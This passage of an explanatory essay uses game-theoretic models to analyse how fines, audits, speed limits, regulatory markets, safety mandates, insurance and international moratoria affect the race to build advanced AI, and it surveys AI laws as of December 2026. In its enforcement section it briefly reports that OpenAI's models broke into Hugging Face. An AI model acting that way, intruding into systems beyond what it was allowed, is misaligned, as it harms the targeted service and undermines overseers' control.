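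A player cannot pay a fine larger than what it has. An Unsafe player that beats a Safe one ends with 121.6, or with nothing if it has a setback. Even a regulator that took everything from each winner it caught would have to catch more than 46 percent of them to deter Unsafe play. Below that rate, only better audits or a different kind of penalty would help.

The fine must also be large for the first offence. A fine of 5.6 per Unsafe round adds up to 50.4 over nine rounds, but a player can choose Unsafe just once, finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. That player's expected payoff is 109.2 before the fine and 103.6 after it. To prevent this, the expected fine for a single Unsafe round has to exceed 50.2. Random audits are weak against one-time offenders. If audits catch one Unsafe round in five, they catch an always-Unsafe player at least once in 87 percent of races, but a one-time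 offender in only 20 percent.

Under a speed limit, an Unsafe player can still skip the cost of care but can no longer move faster than a Safe one. The two then tie, and always playing Unsafe earns 61.2 instead of 109.4. A small fine can remove the remaining advantage of 2.2. Above a risk of 13.2 percent, no fine is necessary because Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Without the limit, that is true only above 92.1 percent. The prisoner's dilemma also begins at 13.2 percent without the limit, so the limit eliminates it.

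A subsidy large enough to keep both players Safe would cost the government more than 100 per race, nearly as much as the players earn together, whereas a fine that deters everyone is never collected. Tsoy finds a similar trade-off in his model of an AI provider and its business customers. Audits and fines raise spending on safety but lower the profits from adopting AI, while subsidies raise both but use public money. He assumes perfect enforcement, the condition under which fines work best.

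### When regulation blocks useful speed

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues include a regulator that catches Unsafe developers with some probability in each round. A caught developer loses that round's income but stays in the race. The effect of this penalty depends on how near the prize is.

In the short race, the prize is 10,000 and a Safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it. An Unsafe developer that beats a Safe one gains an average of 150 a round from the prize and 2.4 from the market. A regulator that catches it half the time reduces its gain by only 1.2 a round, so the boundaries between the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones hardly move. Regulation is useful in the dilemma zone, but only if it affects speed or the prize.

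When the prize is very distant, the same regulator is powerful. If it catches half of all Unsafe rounds, always-Safe developers outcompete always-Unsafe ones at every level of risk. But at a risk of 20 percent, two unregulated Unsafe developers would each earn 1.6 per round, compared with 1 if both were Safe. Han and colleagues therefore favour weaker monitoring in long races when the risk is low. As in the short race, harm to outsiders could reverse this advice.

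#### Sanctions and rewards from other developers

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* models a race in which Safe developers can directly change their rivals' speed. A developer could slow an Unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and speed up a Safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

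Suppose Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as Safe work, and a Safe developer gives up one step per round to take one step from its Unsafe rival. The Safe developer comes to a halt and the rival crawls on at half a step. The rival still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about a third as much per round. In general, if the race now takes *r* rounds, punishing beats Unsafe development in the risk-dominance test when

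*p*r > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

In this example the threshold is 60 percent, compared with 78 percent without sanctions. A sanction can therefore help even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. But if sanctions hurt the punisher little and the offender a lot, punishers also take over when the risk is low, even though two Unsafe developers would earn more there.

Rewards don't have this side effect. If a reward adds 3 to a Safe rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers who give rewards beat Unsafe ones when the risk is above 44 percent. These rewarders remain rare, though, because other Safe developers accept the help without returning it and then lose out to Unsafe ones. Unsafe development still spreads at low risk.

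The paper recommends rewards when the risk is still unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. But if an undetected danger could kill many people, a government might reasonably accept losing some innovation while it finds out how large the danger is.

### Regulators with incentives of their own

A government may not know enough about AI to check the labs itself. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han ask what the government should pay the regulators for.

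Each regulator decides whether to adopt good tests, which lowers its payoff by 1. A regulator with good tests catches an Unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and one without them never does. The companies see this decision before they choose between Safe and Unsafe. When the setback risk is 60 percent, they play Safe if the regulator has good tests and Unsafe if it doesn't.

When regulators earn a bounty for each Unsafe company they catch, a regulator with good tests earns no bounties because its tests deter Unsafe work. It loses the 1 it invested, while a regulator that invests nothing breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to Unsafe work.

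Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator 1.2 per company, but takes the money back if it discovers Unsafe work that the regulator missed.

| Regulator's profit | Invests in good tests | Does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment of 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If poor tests never catch an Unsafe company, the payment only has to exceed the cost of good tests. If they catch one with probability *p*, the payment has to exceed 1/(1 − *p*²) times that cost, because regulators who use poor tests sometimes keep the money.

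If payments rose above about 2.8, regulators would invest even where the companies would stay Unsafe anyway. Bova and colleagues find that high payments lead to over-regulation of low-risk work. In their example, a detection rate of about 60 percent brings the companies' behaviour closest to what maximises total earnings.

The scheme moves part of enforcement to the government, which has to discover what the regulators missed. Accidents reveal some of this, but a vigilant incentive is weak against a danger that stays hidden until it is too late. The companies in the model also cannot choose a lenient regulator, whereas labs hire their own auditors under the White House Accord.

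### A safety mandate and a speed limit

If a government required labs to do more safety research without limiting their speed, labs in Gan's model would react by racing harder, as in the estimate for the White House Accord.

A racing lab in that model accepts another month of delay only if the month would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. More safety research leaves less hazard for each further month to remove. At the old speed, another month of delay no longer reduces the hazard enough to make up for the advantage the lab loses, so the lab speeds up.

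| Safety share required | Capability research | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The faster race accounts for only part of the remaining risk, because labs in this model would move fast enough to face a very high risk even if they didn't speed up. If labs kept research at 50 percent while raising safety to 25 percent, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent, a reduction of 29 percentage points. The labs' reaction raises the risk to 54 percent, which undoes about 8 of those points. Gan gets a similar result when safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful. In that case, the faster race undoes between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

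The same formulas allow a comparison with a limit on research that leaves the safety share at 5 percent.

| Rule for all three labs | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 75% |
| At least 25% of compute for safety | 16 | 54% |
| At most 10% for capability research | 28 | 52% |
| At most 5% for capability research | 33 | 40% |

A 25 percent safety mandate and a 10 percent research limit reduce the risk by about the same amount. The labs finish a year earlier under the mandate, which would appeal to anyone who wants the benefits of advanced AI soon. But a stricter research limit can reduce the risk much further, to 6 percent at the pace that is best for the labs jointly. Under the mandate, the labs also put all their remaining compute into research and leave none for customers.

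As that last result suggests, the offset depends most on the assumption in Gan's model that serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff, so a lab loses nothing by moving its chips from customers to research. A real lab would lose revenue and probably speed up less. The offset also requires labs to recognise that they have become safer and adjust their speed accordingly. A lab that ignored the risk of catastrophe would already be going as fast as it wanted, so requiring it to do safety research would not make it go faster.

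Both rules would be hard to enforce. A lab could relabel capability research as safety research to meet a mandate, especially when the same work makes a model more reliable and more capable. It could also describe research as customer service to get around a research limit. Auditors would need to see what a lab's chips were doing as well as how many it had assigned to each department.

### Harm larger than a company can pay for

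In the earlier example, Unsafe play carried a 10 percent risk of a setback. Making the player pay for 600 of harm to outsiders added an expected cost of 60, which was enough to deter Unsafe play. But a setback also wipes out everything the player has earned, so a player with no other assets pays nothing, and liability does not affect its choice. A player with reserves of 200 expects to pay only 20 and still plays Unsafe. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes.

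Compulsory insurance can collect the money before the accident. An insurer that knows a player will always be Unsafe has to charge at least 60 to cover the expected harm, while a Safe player's cover costs nothing. The premium lowers the Unsafe player's expected payoff from 109.4 to 49.4, so Safe is better. If the insurer cannot tell the two players apart and charges both the same premium, insurance gives neither a reason to be careful. It can even make a player with reserves less careful, because the insurer would now pay for the harm, a problem known as moral hazard.

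Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, make it pay the first part of any loss, or fund safety research that benefits all their customers. But some have underpriced risks to win business or accepted superficial compliance. Trout expects market forces to do more to prevent faulty products than catastrophes that harm third parties, so insurance has more to add for such catastrophes.

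Trout proposes requiring a few major developers of frontier AI to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each lab would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they take good precautions. A single specialised insurer would also have no competitor to undercut it. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

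The US nuclear industry has a comparable arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds their coverage, up to a limit on their total liability. Operators do not pay for damage above that limit, so the judgment-proof problem remains for the largest accidents. An AI mutual would also have a limit, and no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction.

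The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If always playing Unsafe at 10 percent risk led to such an accident half the time, damages of 115 would make Safe the better choice against a Safe rival, and an Unsafe winner could afford to pay them. But this works only if dangerous AI tends to cause smaller accidents first, and if courts can recognise which of them could have been much worse.

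### The law in December 2026

The main laws on frontier AI combine disclosure with fines. None sets a limit on how fast labs may improve their models.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
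| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Registration, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Proposal before Congress | Would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | None in force |

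Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a US think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The US still has no general federal law on private AI systems.

#### Fines and the chance of being caught

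For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's current rate, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion. A state fine of $1 million would equal about ten minutes of that revenue. In the private race at 10 percent risk, the expected fine has to be about 41 percent of an Unsafe winner's total earnings to deter Unsafe play. The game's numbers are invented, but they suggest that the state fines are too small to stop a lab from racing for a large prize. The fines may still be large enough to make a lab file a report, which takes little effort.

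The EU's power to take a model off the market is much stronger, since it can remove the reward for arriving first. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) says the EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents.

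The chance of being caught may be the weaker part. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

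New York is also preparing to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will assess advanced systems and help the state review the labs' safety frameworks.

#### What disclosure can do

Disclosure has no effect in the private race at 10 percent risk, but at 60 percent it could lead a player to be careful by making the player confident enough that its rival will be careful too. A published safety framework might provide some of that confidence if outsiders could check that the lab followed it.

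New York's incident reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They can help officials notice a pattern of accidents without showing rivals how to copy a dangerous capability, but customers cannot use them to choose a safer lab.

The state laws also leave the decision to release a model with the lab. 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically blocking the release of any model that failed an independent safety test.

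The proposed superintelligence ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. In a race game, it would remove both the fast move and the prize of superintelligence for American labs. Its effect on the whole race would depend on what labs in other countries did.

### Rules that stop at a border

Suppose only one of the two players in the private race can be fined, and the other always plays Unsafe. An expected fine of 52 would deter the regulated player from playing Unsafe against a Safe rival, but not against an Unsafe one. Here the regulated player expects a payoff of 9.2 from playing Unsafe, even after the fine, and 5.4 from playing Safe.

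A fine above 55.8 makes the regulated player careful and, at 10 percent risk, halves the expected number of setbacks per race from 0.2 to 0.1. But the player's earnings fall from 61.2 to 5.4 and its rival wins the prize, so the player would pay up to the difference, 55.8, to move out of the regulator's reach. A government that wanted both safety and a successful domestic industry would be under pressure to weaken the rule.

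The EU avoids part of this problem by regulating access to its market, wherever a company is based. An American or Chinese lab that sells a model in Europe has to follow the same rules as a European one, so moving its headquarters would not help. But the lab could keep the model out of Europe and give up the revenue. It could also use the model internally to build a successor, and a rule tied to sales has less effect on a model that is not sold.

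European officials are therefore also seeking an international agreement. According to Uuk, they are raising the issue at the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hope that the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make the United States more willing to negotiate. Governments have the same temptation to cheat on an agreement as labs do.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

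*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two countries could each want a moratorium on superintelligence out of pure self-interest. Each country chooses once between racing and pausing. A racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would do harm *C* to both countries. A safe win is worth 1, so *C* is the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. A country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

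Racing raises a country's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. The effect is smaller when technological uncertainty, σ, is high. For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give these limits for *C*.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

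Between the limits, the game is a stag hunt. Above the upper limit, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier to achieve.

In an unequal race, another possible outcome is that only the leader pauses. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other country races because cutting corners on safety is its best chance of catching up.

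Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite opinion polls, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a 2023 letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. This evidence suggests growing concern but doesn't measure *C*, and a worried government may still think losing to its rival would be worse. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and also campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe.

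The model's weakest assumption is that a country can pause and still win. "Pausing" here means developing superintelligence more slowly and without risk, so when both countries pause, one of them still gets the prize. Under a real moratorium, neither would build superintelligence while the ban lasted.

Suppose instead that a paused country cannot win, and that a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each country, as in the first row of the table. A country that races alone is certain to finish first, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Each country prefers to keep the moratorium if *C* is above 2.3, so a stable agreement is still possible.

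But neither country would now pause alone. If its rival races, a country gets −0.15*C* by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing. As in Tan's model, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so racing is better however terrible the catastrophe would be. Self-interest can therefore support a moratorium only if each country is confident enough that the other will observe it. The confidence required is at least 52 percent if a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, and 27 percent if it is ten times as bad.
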